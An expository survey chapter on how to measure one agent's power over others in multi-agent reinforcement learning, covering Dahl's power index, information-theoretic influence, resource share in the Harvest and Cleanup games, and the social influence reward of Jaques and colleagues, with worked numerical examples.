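# Measuring one agent's power over others in multi-agent reinforcement learning

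## What a measure of power over others has to capture

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Sometimes one agent gains power over the others, for example by controlling a passage they need, taking food before they reach it, or sending signals that influence what they do. Researchers have proposed several measures of this power, but they don't all measure the same thing because "power" has several meanings.

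### Markov games, policies and returns

The usual model is the Markov game. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define it by the number of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function T, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1. At every step, all the agents act at once. T gives the probability of each next state given the current state s and the joint action a, and each agent i receives its own reward R_i(s, a).

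An example game has two agents, a keeper and a picker, and an apple tree behind a gate. The game has two states, gate open and gate shut. At each step, the keeper sets a lever that determines whether the gate will be open at the next step, and the picker either picks or waits. The picker earns 1 if it picks while the gate is open and 0 otherwise. The keeper earns 1 at every step whatever happens. The gate starts open, and the game lasts three steps.

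A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions given what it observes, such as "always leave the lever on open" or "shut the gate with probability 0.3". An agent's return is the expected sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a picker that picks at every step gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 if the keeper leaves the gate open. If the keeper shuts the gate at the first step and keeps it shut, the picker gets 1. The keeper's own return is 2.71 in both cases.

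A best response is a policy that earns an agent the highest return it can get, given the other agents' policies. When every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. In the gate game, the keeper loses nothing by shutting the gate, so any keeper policy forms an equilibrium with a picker that always picks. The two agents can therefore be in equilibrium whether or not the picker eats.

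### Influence in bits

Some of the proposed measures come from information theory. Suppose the keeper also has a bell, and the picker can walk left or right. Over a long run the picker goes left half the time, but after the bell it goes left with probability 0.9. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is one way to put a number on that change. It compares a probability distribution P with a baseline distribution Q:

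D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P is the picker's behaviour after the bell (0.9 left, 0.1 right) and Q is its average behaviour (0.5 and 0.5), so

D = 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits.

One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, and a bell that completely determined the picker's direction would score exactly 1 in this case. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is also asymmetric. Swapping P and Q here gives about 0.74 bits, so it matters which distribution serves as the baseline.

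Mutual information is the average of this divergence over the signal's possible values. Suppose the keeper rings the bell on half of all steps. For the picker to go left half the time overall, it must go left with probability 0.1 when the bell is silent. By symmetry, the divergence is also 0.53 bits when the bell is silent, so the mutual information between bell and direction is 0.53 bits. Hearing whether the bell rang therefore removes about half of the uncertainty about where the picker will go. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are statistically independent.

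Neither quantity reflects what the influence is used for. A bell that sends the picker to a second tree gets the same score as one that sends it into a ditch. Both quantities also depend only on probabilities, so the score would still be 0.53 bits if the bell had no effect and the keeper had learned to ring it whenever the picker was about to turn left. Political scientists encountered this second problem long before multi-agent reinforcement learning existed.

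### Power to, power over

Discussions of power still tend to begin with Robert Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957), as the political scientist David Baldwin notes in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". A man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them if they would have done so anyway. A policeman has power over drivers when he makes cars turn at a junction where most would have gone straight.

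Dahl then defined the amount of A's power over B as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B does x when A does w, and p₂ is the probability that B does x when A does not do w. In his example, a student has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. For the keeper's bell, M is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When M is zero, B's response is statistically independent of A's act, which is also the condition for zero mutual information. Unlike mutual information, M can be negative, as when a son goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn.

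Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by how much the chance of a bill's passing shifted with each senator's vote. Dahl pointed out that a senator who took no position beforehand, guessed which way the majority would go and voted with it would come out at the top of such a ranking, even though the Senate would have power over him, not the other way round. He called this the problem of the chameleon. He thought that observing what senators did before the vote would solve it, but he doubted that anyone could collect such data in quantity. Researchers who work with simulated agents can test for influence much more easily, because they can rerun the same step with a different action for one agent and see what changes.

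Dahl's difficulty with comparing power also arises in multi-agent reinforcement learning. He asked whether a lecturer who can get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon has more power than a police department that can stop about half the drivers on nearby streets from overstaying the parking limit. He thought the question had no answer unless someone first decided to treat the two cases as comparable. The range of responses, the number of people and the change in probability have no natural common scale, so any single figure for an agent's power over several others depends on a decision about how to compare them.

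In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, William Riker (1964) compared Dahl's definition of power with four others and concluded that the five had at least four distinct meanings. Some definitions, which he called ego-oriented, measured a person's ability to secure outcomes for himself. Others, including Dahl's, were other-oriented. This is close to the distinction between power to, the ability to reach one's own goals, and power over, the ability to change what another agent does, can do or receives. In Riker's example, three people have equal chances to settle an outcome and no influence on one another. The Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often a voter is in a position to cast the deciding vote, gives each of them one third, while Dahl's M is zero for every pair.

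Riker objected that definitions like Dahl's treat a cause as a recipe. They identify something A can do to bring about B's response while holding every other condition fixed, so they never fully explain the outcome. He recommended making the concept of power more ego-oriented. That seems like the wrong advice for finding out who could hurt whom, because an index that always sums to one assigns power even when no agent can affect another. His objection is harder to dismiss, because the keeper's M depends on what everyone else in the environment was doing when it was measured, and it could be quite different under another set of policies.

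A can have power over what B does, what B receives or what B can do. Dahl's M measures power over what B does. The sociologist Georg Karlsson, whose definition Riker also discusses, looked at what B receives. He defined A's power over B as the highest reward that A's choices can bring B, minus the lowest. If we treat the whole gate game as one choice, the keeper's power over the picker on this definition is 2.71 − 1 = 1.71. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of power over what B can do. An AI scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for other members of the team to coordinate their own work. They lose options even though the assistant gives them no orders and need not intend to get in their way.

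These three can differ even in tiny games. A picker that tries to pick at every step behaves the same way whether the gate is open or shut, so the keeper has no effect on what the picker does but changes more than half of what it receives.

### Power held and power used

A keeper that never closes the gate is still able to close it. Riker distinguished power, the ability to exercise influence, from cause, the actual exercise of it. Philosophers have not settled how much this difference matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination (2018) lists among the main disputes whether someone can dominate merely by having a certain kind of power, or only by exercising or abusing it.

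This difference matters for measurement, as the bell example shows. Suppose the picker still goes left with probability 0.9 after the bell and 0.1 after silence, but the keeper rings only once in a hundred steps. M is still 0.8, but the mutual information falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.025, because the keeper is silent on nearly every step. The keeper's power over the picker has not weakened. Mutual information under the policies that agents actually follow depends on both how much power an agent has and how often it uses that power, so it can be close to zero even when the power is strong.

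### Dangerous leverage

Power over others is often harmless. Steven Lukes, a well-known critic of Dahl's work, argued in 1974 that A's power is by definition detrimental to B's interests. In 2005 he withdrew the claim and gave seat belts, teaching and parenting as counterexamples. Baldwin, who recounts this, agrees with Dahl that it is better to define power and interests separately, since we can still say everything we might want to about the two together. That seems right for agents in a game as well. It means starting from a neutral notion of power over others and adding harm as a further condition.

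Dangerous leverage is power over others that its holder could use to harm them and that they cannot escape by changing their own behaviour. The definition applies even if the holder has not done anything yet. It also does not require bad intent, following Dahl, whose M does not depend on what A intends to achieve.

An agent's leverage depends heavily on whether its co-player can escape the loss. In the gate game, shutting the gate reduces the picker's return by 1.71, and the picker can do nothing about it. If there were a second tree outside the gate with a reward of 0.9 per step, a picker that found the gate shut could switch trees and get 1 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.54, so the keeper could reduce its return by at most about 0.17. The keeper would control the gate as before but lose most of its leverage. One reasonable way to calculate leverage is therefore to let the co-player make its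 best response first and count only the loss that remains.

It also makes sense for the measure to give an amount, because a yes or no would leave out too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers on domination generally agree that it comes in degrees and that a person may be dominated even if nobody has total power over them. Some count a relationship as inescapable when leaving it would require an unreasonable sacrifice. This standard is looser than strict impossibility and probably more useful for learning agents.

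Safety researchers want to measure one agent's power over others because current tests mostly cannot detect it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and they argue that evaluations of dangerous capabilities must start to take other agents into account. They also expect that deploying agents that can exploit others, whether by making credible threats or by learning another agent's weaknesses over repeated encounters, could bring huge financial or political advantages. Li and Dennis worry about accidental harm. When agents form an efficient assembly line, each becomes a single point of failure, and a fault in any one stops production for all.

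### The quantities researchers have proposed

- Resource share: the fraction of all collected reward or resources that one agent holds.
- Action influence: how much a co-player's choice of action changes, in probability, because of what an agent did.
- One-step adversarial power, from Li and Dennis: how much a co-player could lower an agent's return by acting against it for one step.
- POWER, in capitals to set it apart from the ordinary word: the value an agent can obtain, averaged over many goals it might have.
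- Option value: the worth of having several futures open, for which researchers often count the states an agent can reach.
- Empowerment: the largest mutual information an agent could create between its actions and the later state.
- Effective empowerment, which Yang and colleagues apply to bystanders: the mutual information between actions and later states under the policies the agents actually follow.
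- ICCEA power: a measure, in bits, of how many goals a person can reliably reach given limited knowledge, limited rationality and the behaviour of others.

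## Resource share in the apple-harvesting games

Much of the evidence on resource share, the fraction of the total that one agent holds, comes from Harvest and Cleanup, two games in which agents collect apples on a grid.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Harvest models a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, which anyone can use and which overuse can destroy. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game. An apple gives a reward of 1 to the agent that collects it, and may later regrow in the same spot. The chance of regrowth at each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 0.01 with one or two, 0.05 with three or four, and 0.1 with more. With no apples nearby the chance is zero, so a stripped patch stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Each agent does better in the short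 run by picking fast, but the group does better if everyone leaves some apples unpicked.

Agents in Harvest also have a time-out beam, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit does not directly change anyone's reward, but the target cannot pick apples while it is out, and the attacker loses the time it spent chasing and aiming.

Cleanup models a public good, which some agents must work to provide and all can enjoy. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game. Apples grow in a field fed by a separate body of water, which slowly fills with waste. Apples appear more slowly as waste builds up, and above a threshold they stop appearing. Each episode starts with waste above that threshold, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned the water.

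Cleaning earns nothing, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) points out that an agent cannot harvest while it cleans. The cleaner also loses harvesting time because it has to leave the apple field. An agent therefore earns more by staying among the apples when enough others are cleaning, but none of the agents gets anything if they all stay there.

### Equality and three other outcome measures

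Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number could describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, so they defined four. For N agents with undiscounted returns R₁ to R_N over an episode of T steps, these are:

- Efficiency: the total reward per step, Σ R_i / T.
- Equality: one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality.
- Sustainability: the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, which is later if the apples last longer.
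- Peace: the average number of agents in play, and not in time-out, at each step.

The formula for equality is

E = 1 − ( Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| ) / ( 2N · Σ_i R_i ).

If four agents each collect 10 apples, all the differences are zero and E = 1. If they instead collect 37, 1, 1 and 1, the total is still 40, but the first agent differs from each of the others by 36. The formula counts each pair twice, so the differences add up to 6 × 36 = 216. The divisor is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, and E = 1 − 216/320 = 0.325. The first agent's resource share is 37/40, or 0.925.

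With this formula, equality never falls to zero when returns are positive. If one agent takes everything, E is 0.25 in a group of four and 0.5 in a group of two. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) replaced N in the divisor with N − 1, so that a monopoly scores zero in a group of any size. Their version gives the 37, 1, 1, 1 case an equality of 0.1. Equality figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same divisor.

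Equality also doesn't show which agents hold the reward. Returns of 15, 5, 5, 5 and of 0, 10, 10, 10 both have an equality of 0.75, although one agent has half of the total in the first case and one agent has nothing in the second. Individual shares distinguish the two cases. Perolat and colleagues meant their measures to describe groups, and treating a large share as a sign of power over others requires a further assumption.

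### Territory and aggression

In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own reward. On an open map, the group went through three phases. For about 900 episodes apples stayed plentiful, and the agents soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. Then they became so good at picking apples that they destroyed the stock. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had acted at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to tag each other with the beam, at first only when apples were scarce and later even when apples were plentiful.

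Peace fell in this last phase, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels. Some agents were always in time-out, so fewer were picking at once and the apples could regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which also uses Harvest, attributes the recovery to agents excluding competitors, not to restraint.

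The researchers then gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others out, and collected more apples per episode than they did. This is probably the best evidence that resource share can reflect power over others, since the only built-in difference between the agents was the ability to remove a rival. But the other eleven also contributed to the gap by stripping the rest of the map, which was most of it. If they had harvested more carefully, the tagger's share would have been smaller, even with the same beam.

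In a further experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and the researchers varied the map. When walls enclosed each region and left a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the rewards for a long time. Its lead eventually faded on the basic version of this map, but the others never caught up on a version where one region had denser and therefore faster-growing apples. Adding two more entrances to each region, or removing the interior walls, eliminated the advantage of learning first.

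Earlier the same year, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied aggression in Gathering, a simpler two-player game. Each apple reappears after a fixed delay, however many other apples are nearby, so the players cannot permanently exhaust the supply. A player can remove the other for a set time by hitting it twice with a beam. The researchers varied the apple delay and the length of the removal, trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting, and counted how often they fired while both agents were in play.

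Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. When apples came back faster than one agent could collect them, even agents that gave a lot of weight to future rewards did not learn to attack. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive, which Leibo and colleagues explained by saying that aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience were less aggressive, apparently because the extra experience helped more with dodging than with aiming.

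### The case for resource share

The main argument for resource share is that it is easy to calculate from a record of who collected what. An observer doesn't need the agents' policies, a model of their goals, or the ability to rerun the game with one action changed. Researchers can therefore track every agent through a long training run with almost no extra work, and apply the same measure to systems whose inner workings are secret.

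Resource share can also reveal effects that the group's total reward doesn't show. In Harvest, total reward recovered while the agents were learning to drive each other out, and on the walled maps the equality measure picked up the effect of one agent shutting others out of a region. When agents with identical abilities face the same situation and one of them gets nearly everything in episode after episode, the cause should be investigated.

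Researchers still use these measures. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), in which language models write the agents' policies, scores the results in Gathering and Cleanup on efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses the same four and adds the return of the worst-off agent. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) trains four agents in Cleanup and reports the geometric mean and the minimum of their returns, both of which fall when one agent gets very little. One agent learned to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned under one of the paper's baseline training methods.

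Resource share is a worse measure of power in Harvest and Cleanup than it would be in a game where agents could use the resources they collect. An agent with 37 apples is no faster than an agent with one, and its beam is no stronger. Its share reflects its past success but does not itself affect what the agent can do next.

### The cleaner with no apples

Cleanup is a difficult case for resource share. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in it with several methods, including two standard baselines. In one baseline each agent learned from its own reward, and in the other each learned from the average of both agents' rewards. All ten runs of each baseline ended with one agent cleaning and the other free riding.

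Average equality was 0.34 for the agents that learned from their own reward and 0.06 for those that learned from the average reward. In Wei and colleagues' version of the formula, these values correspond to splits of roughly 83 to 17 and 97 to 3. When the researchers applied the same formula to how much each agent cleaned, both baselines scored zero because one agent in each pair did all the cleaning.

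Resource share makes the free rider look dominant even though its apples depend on the cleaner. If the cleaner stops, waste builds up until nothing grows. The cleaner would lose little by stopping, since it gets so few apples. It is in much the same position as the keeper in the gate game, who could cut off the picker's supply without losing anything.

The cleaner's leverage depends on whether another agent can replace it. Suppose a picker collects 10 apples per episode while a cleaner collects none. If the picker cannot clean, it gets nothing when the cleaner stops, so the cleaner's leverage is 10 apples. If the picker can clean, and could still collect 4 apples by splitting its time between cleaning and picking, the leverage is 6. In both cases, the picker's share is 1, the cleaner's is 0, and Perolat and colleagues' equality measure is 0.5.

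The published experiments include both conditions. All agents in the standard game can clean, although a learned policy that never cleans may take a long time to change. But to show that Cleanup is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to free ride by removing their ability to clean. Those agents could not replace the cleaners and depended on them completely.

In larger groups, too, some agents, possibly the cleaners, end up with no apples. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mainly trained agents to influence each other's actions, but for comparison they also trained groups of five in Cleanup to value the collective reward. These groups collected more apples in total, but some of their members never received any reward. Across all the settings they tried, every group that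 scored more than 20 points in total had at least one agent that finished at or below zero.

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that had no training in the game. They built a harder version of Cleanup, in which agents must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, and had five different models control one agent each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while two of the other models almost stopped. Claude's return was far lower than in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. The experiment used only three random seeds, so the exact ranking of the models may change with more seeds.

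Guo and colleagues also measured how widely the single-model teams spread the cleaning. Their "effective number of cleaners" is 1/Σ s_i², where s_i is agent i's share of the waste removed. It is 5 if five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. If one agent does 60% of the cleaning and the other four do 10% each, it is 1/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 2.5. This number fell from one trial to the next for nearly every model.

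Counting work as well as apples is an improvement because it draws attention to the cleaner, but it does not show how much the others depend on the cleaner. According to their notes, some agents stopped cleaning because others were already doing it, so they might well start again if the cleaner quit. On the other hand, agents in this version learn a tool pair only by using it themselves, so a free rider that never learned the right pairs could not take over at once. To measure the dependence, an experimenter could stop the cleaner and see how far everyone else's harvest falls.

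### Large shares without a hold on anyone

Resource share can also suggest power where there is none. When apples are plentiful in Gathering, a quicker agent might collect more than its rival without interfering with it. Jaques and colleagues describe runs of Harvest in which one agent got nothing because it never learned to collect apples. The others had larger shares, and the total rose because fewer agents were competing for the stock, but no agent had done anything to the failed one. The researchers discarded these runs. Equality alone would not have distinguished these runs from ones in which other agents had driven an agent off.

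In a less obvious example, Perolat and colleagues compared groups with different numbers of taggers late in training. Taggers always earned more on average than non-taggers, but an additional tagger could also raise the non-taggers' average return. When more than five agents did not tag, turning one more tagger into a non-tagger lowered that average, presumably because fewer agents were kept out of the game and the pressure on the apples increased. Individual non-taggers still lost apples whenever a beam hit them. This comparison is closer to a measure of power over others than equality is, because it shows how other agents' returns change when one agent changes its policy.

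In a small game that Hughes and colleagues call Take apples, an agent's share of the apples does not show how much power it has over the other agent. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and the left room has twice as many apples as the right. The right agent can press a button that removes every apple the left agent hasn't yet collected. Agents that learned only from their own reward did not press it, since they gained nothing by doing so. The left agent therefore ended up with about two thirds of the apples, although the right agent could have removed nearly all of the left agent's supply. When the researchers trained agents to dislike having less than others, the right agent pressed the button.

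### How much depends on the map and the rules

Perolat and colleagues' results on inequality depended heavily on the map. The basic walled map, the one with extra entrances and the one without interior walls had the same number of apples in the same places, and the agents had the same abilities on each, so the walls made the difference. A low equality score on the basic walled map may therefore reflect how easy it is to guard an entrance more than it reflects the agent that happened to guard it. The agent's control of the entrance is still real, but it may disappear if the same policy runs on another map.

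The choice of game can matter just as much. When Wei and colleagues' agents learned only from their own reward, equality was 0.34 in Cleanup and 0.99 in Harvest, although the Harvest figure comes from a single random seed. Both agents have the same job in Harvest, but in Cleanup, once one agent is cleaning, the other has a reason to stay away from the water.

Even the name "Harvest" does not guarantee the same rules. Hughes and colleagues changed the regrowth probabilities when they adopted the game:

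| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Dense patches regrow half as fast in the later version, so guarding one should be worth less. None of these papers isolates the effect of regrowth on equality in Harvest. It probably has one, since Leibo and colleagues found that changing how quickly apples returned made their agents more or less aggressive.

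Hughes and colleagues also replaced the time-out beam with a fining beam, which takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Returns can then become negative, which can break the equality formula. If one agent finishes with 10 and the other with −40, the total is −30 and the formula gives an equality of about 1.83, though the maximum should be 1. Wei and colleagues used this beam and saw negative returns early in training, before their agents learned not to punish each other. When totals are small, a few apples can change the shares a lot, and Guo and colleagues warn that the Gini coefficient is less reliable when agents eat few apples.

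## Influence on what other agents do: the social influence reward

An agent can change what other agents do without collecting any extra apples, so its share of resources may not change. Action influence measures the change in behaviour directly. In the best-known version, Jaques and colleagues calculated at each step how much one agent's action had shifted another agent's choice, and rewarded the first agent in proportion. They wanted to train agents to coordinate and communicate, but the quantity they used also measures power over what others do.

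### From counterfactual actions to a score

Call the influencing agent k and its co-player j, and suppose that j sees k's action before choosing its own. The calculation for one step is:

1. Record k's action a_k and the probabilities with which j then chooses each of its own actions, p(a_j | a_k, s_j), where s_j is what j observes.
2. Replace a_k with other actions k could have taken, keep everything else fixed, and work out j's probabilities again for each.
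3. Average j's responses over all of k's possible actions, weighting each by the probability that k takes it. This average, p(a_j | s_j), is how j would act if it took no account of k.
4. Take the Kullback-Leibler divergence of j's actual response from the average one.

Adding up the divergences for all co-players gives k's influence reward:

c_k = Σ_j D( p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ_ã p(ã | s_j) · p(a_j | ã, s_j) )

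Agent k then learns from αe + βc_k, where e is its reward from the game and α and β are weights the researchers choose.

Suppose the keeper walks towards a tree on a quarter of all steps and otherwise stands still. The picker heads for the tree with probability 0.8 if the keeper walks and 0.2 if it doesn't, so on average it does so with probability 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. When the keeper walks, its influence is

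0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.35) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.65) ≈ 0.61 bits.

When it stands still, the same calculation gives about 0.08 bits, because the picker's response is then close to its average behaviour.

Jaques and colleagues held constant both j's view of the game and its memory of earlier steps. This mostly solves Dahl's problem of the chameleon. Two agents that walk towards an apple they can both see will act alike, but neither earns any influence reward unless its move changes what the other does.

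### Why the average score is mutual information

The mutual information between the two agents' actions, in a given situation, is

I(A_k; A_j) = Σ p(a_k, a_j) · log₂[ p(a_k, a_j) / ( p(a_k) · p(a_j) ) ].

The joint probability p(a_k, a_j) equals p(a_k) · p(a_j | a_k). Substituting this cancels p(a_k) inside the logarithm, and collecting the terms for each of k's actions leaves

I(A_k; A_j) = Σ p(a_k) · D( p(a_j | a_k) ‖ p(a_j) ).

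The divergence on the right is k's influence on j when k takes action a_k. Mutual information is therefore the average influence score over the actions k takes. For the keeper, it is 0.25 × 0.61 + 0.75 × 0.08, or about 0.21 bits.

Jaques and colleagues based the reward on the score for each individual action because they expected this to make it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions have influence. They also tried other measures of the difference between the two distributions and found that the results changed little. With several co-players, the reward sums the bits of influence over each one, so influencing four agents slightly can count as much as controlling one. Summing is one possible answer to Dahl's question of how to compare power over different people, but the derivation gives no reason to prefer it to others.

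### Three experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

The experiments tested the measure by training groups of agents with a reward for influence and checking whether they collected more apples. The agents played Cleanup and Harvest in groups of five. The baseline agents learned from their own game reward with the standard method asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). Each experiment also included a control group with the same kind of network as the influence agents but no influence reward. The researchers plotted results from the best settings they found for each method, with five random seeds and 99.5% confidence intervals.

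In the first experiment, some agents were influencers and the rest were not, so the set-up fixed in advance who could influence whom. Influencers moved first at each step, and the others could take their actions into account even when the influencers were out of sight. One influencer worked best in Cleanup and three in Harvest. In both games, the influence groups eventually collected significantly more reward than both the baseline and the control group.

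The second experiment gave every agent a message channel. At each step, an agent sent one symbol, which the others read at the next step. The best settings used nine possible symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The researchers computed influence with the same formula, using the message in place of the action. One part of each agent's network chose its actions and learned only from the game's reward. Another part chose its messages and could also learn from influence. In Cleanup, the best setting had α = 0 for the messages, so agents learned what to send from influence alone. In both games, groups with the influence reward learned faster and collected more for most of training.

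Both of those experiments could have used direct access to the agents' policies, which an outside observer often lacks. In the third, each agent learned a model to predict the others' next actions and used it to estimate what they would have done had the agent acted differently. Because inaccurate predictions would make the score noisy, an agent earned influence reward only for influencing agents it could see. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together. The influence groups again collected more than a control group that learned the same kind of model but earned no influence reward.

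The final collective rewards were:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through learned models | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the baseline in both games, but none beat the inequity-averse agents in both. The advantage over the baseline remained when the researchers plotted the five best settings for each method, so it does not seem to come from one lucky configuration. It also remained when they multiplied total reward by equality. These results are decent evidence that the influence reward helps these groups learn, but much weaker evidence about power, because a group can earn a high total reward whether one agent directs the rest or they all help each other.

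### An apple out of sight

An episode from the first experiment shows what a high score can mean. In a run of Cleanup with a single influencer, drawn in purple, the other agents wandered about while they waited for apples to grow, but the purple agent moved only when it was going after an apple. At one point it set off towards an apple that a yellow agent could not see. Its movement therefore revealed that there was an apple in that direction, and the yellow agent's probabilities for its next action changed.

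The purple agent also conveyed information by standing still, which indicated to an agent that had been cleaning the water, and could not see the apple field, that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance, which bees use to tell each other where to find food.

The purple agent influenced the yellow agent but had little leverage over it. The yellow agent changed course because the information was useful, and it could have ignored the purple agent and been no worse off than if the purple agent had not been there. The purple agent scored highly because its movement was hard for the yellow agent to predict and worth reacting to.

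The researchers concede that agents might also influence each other's actions in uncooperative ways. Their version of both games includes the fining beam, and an agent that learned to run from it would give the attacker a high influence score. This probably didn't happen often in the successful runs, since every hit takes 51 points off the group's total. But the low rate of fining would then be due to the game's rewards, not the influence measure, which would not distinguish threats from helpful signals.

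### Whether influential messages must help the listener

Jaques and colleagues thought that messages were different because a listener can ignore them. In their second experiment, the part of the listener's network that chose its actions learned only from the game's reward. They argued that the listener would therefore react to a message only if doing so increased its reward, so an influential message had to contain useful information.

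Two results fit this argument. Influence was rare, rising above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, as expected if listeners reacted only to relevant messages. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that others influenced more also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

The correlations don't establish that listening caused the higher rewards, because settings that help agents learn may lead them both to listen more closely and to collect more apples. Jaques and colleagues also qualify the claim. Their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that gave unreliable information would lose its influence over time, but they note that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

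Even with repeated meetings and perfect learning, the argument has a gap, because a threat is also useful information. Suppose the keeper wants the nearest tree for itself and signals that it will shut the gate unless the picker goes to a poorer one. The picker would earn 1 per step at the nearest tree if left alone, 0.5 at the poorer tree, and 0 if the gate is shut. If the keeper carries out its threats, a picker that learns only from its own reward will learn to obey. Listening to the message earns the picker more than ignoring it, but only half of what it would earn if left alone. Jaques and colleagues' argument covers only the first comparison.

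### Signalling without listening

Agents can also appear to communicate when they are not. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change the receiver's behaviour. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which both act at once and a table gives each agent's payoff. The payoffs changed every round and were visible to both agents, who could exchange messages without penalty before acting.

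The messages carried information about the sender's next action. The mutual information between message and action, which Lowe and colleagues call speaker consistency, was 0.20 when each agent had two actions, 0.51 with four and 0.54 with eight. They then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it, so that what an agent sent could have no effect. Speaker consistency hardly changed, at 0.20, 0.49 and 0.60.

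The messages matched the actions by accident, because both came from the same internal layers, which had learned to separate situations according to the action to take. With separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02.

Jaques and colleagues cite higher speaker consistency as a sign that the influence reward made communication more meaningful. Their message agents also used shared layers, but the accidental effect of shared layers that Lowe and colleagues found cannot fully explain the higher consistency, because the control agents had shared layers too. However, speaker consistency measures only the sender's behavior, so it is not evidence that other agents responded to the messages.

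To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. It is closely related to the influence reward, which was developed at about the same time. It compares the receiver's action probabilities under different messages in the same situation. In 89% of the games where each agent had two actions, and in nearly all the larger games, changing the message barely changed the receiver's action probabilities.

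Jaques and colleagues also reported instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one agent's message and another's next action, averaged over all situations. This averaging can hide influence. Suppose the keeper's bell sends the picker to whichever of two trees has ripe apples, silence sends it to the other, and each tree is ripe half the time. The picker always obeys, but it goes left equally often after the bell and after silence, so instantaneous coordination is zero. The influence reward compares responses within one situation, so it is one bit if the keeper rings half the time.

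Lowe and colleagues' results therefore support influence as a better measure than speaker consistency or instantaneous coordination. They do not support the claim that influence helps the listener, since positive listening requires only that the listener's behaviour changes. A version of their scrambling test could provide some evidence by training the same agents with real and with random messages and comparing the listeners' rewards. Removing the channel would be less informative. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that the channel's extra capacity might help agents learn even if they never use it to communicate.

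### When the listener has nothing to gain

Jaques and colleagues' argument about messages also requires that listeners learn how to act from the game's reward alone. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) studies agents that also earn a reward for being influenced, which the paper calls impressionability.

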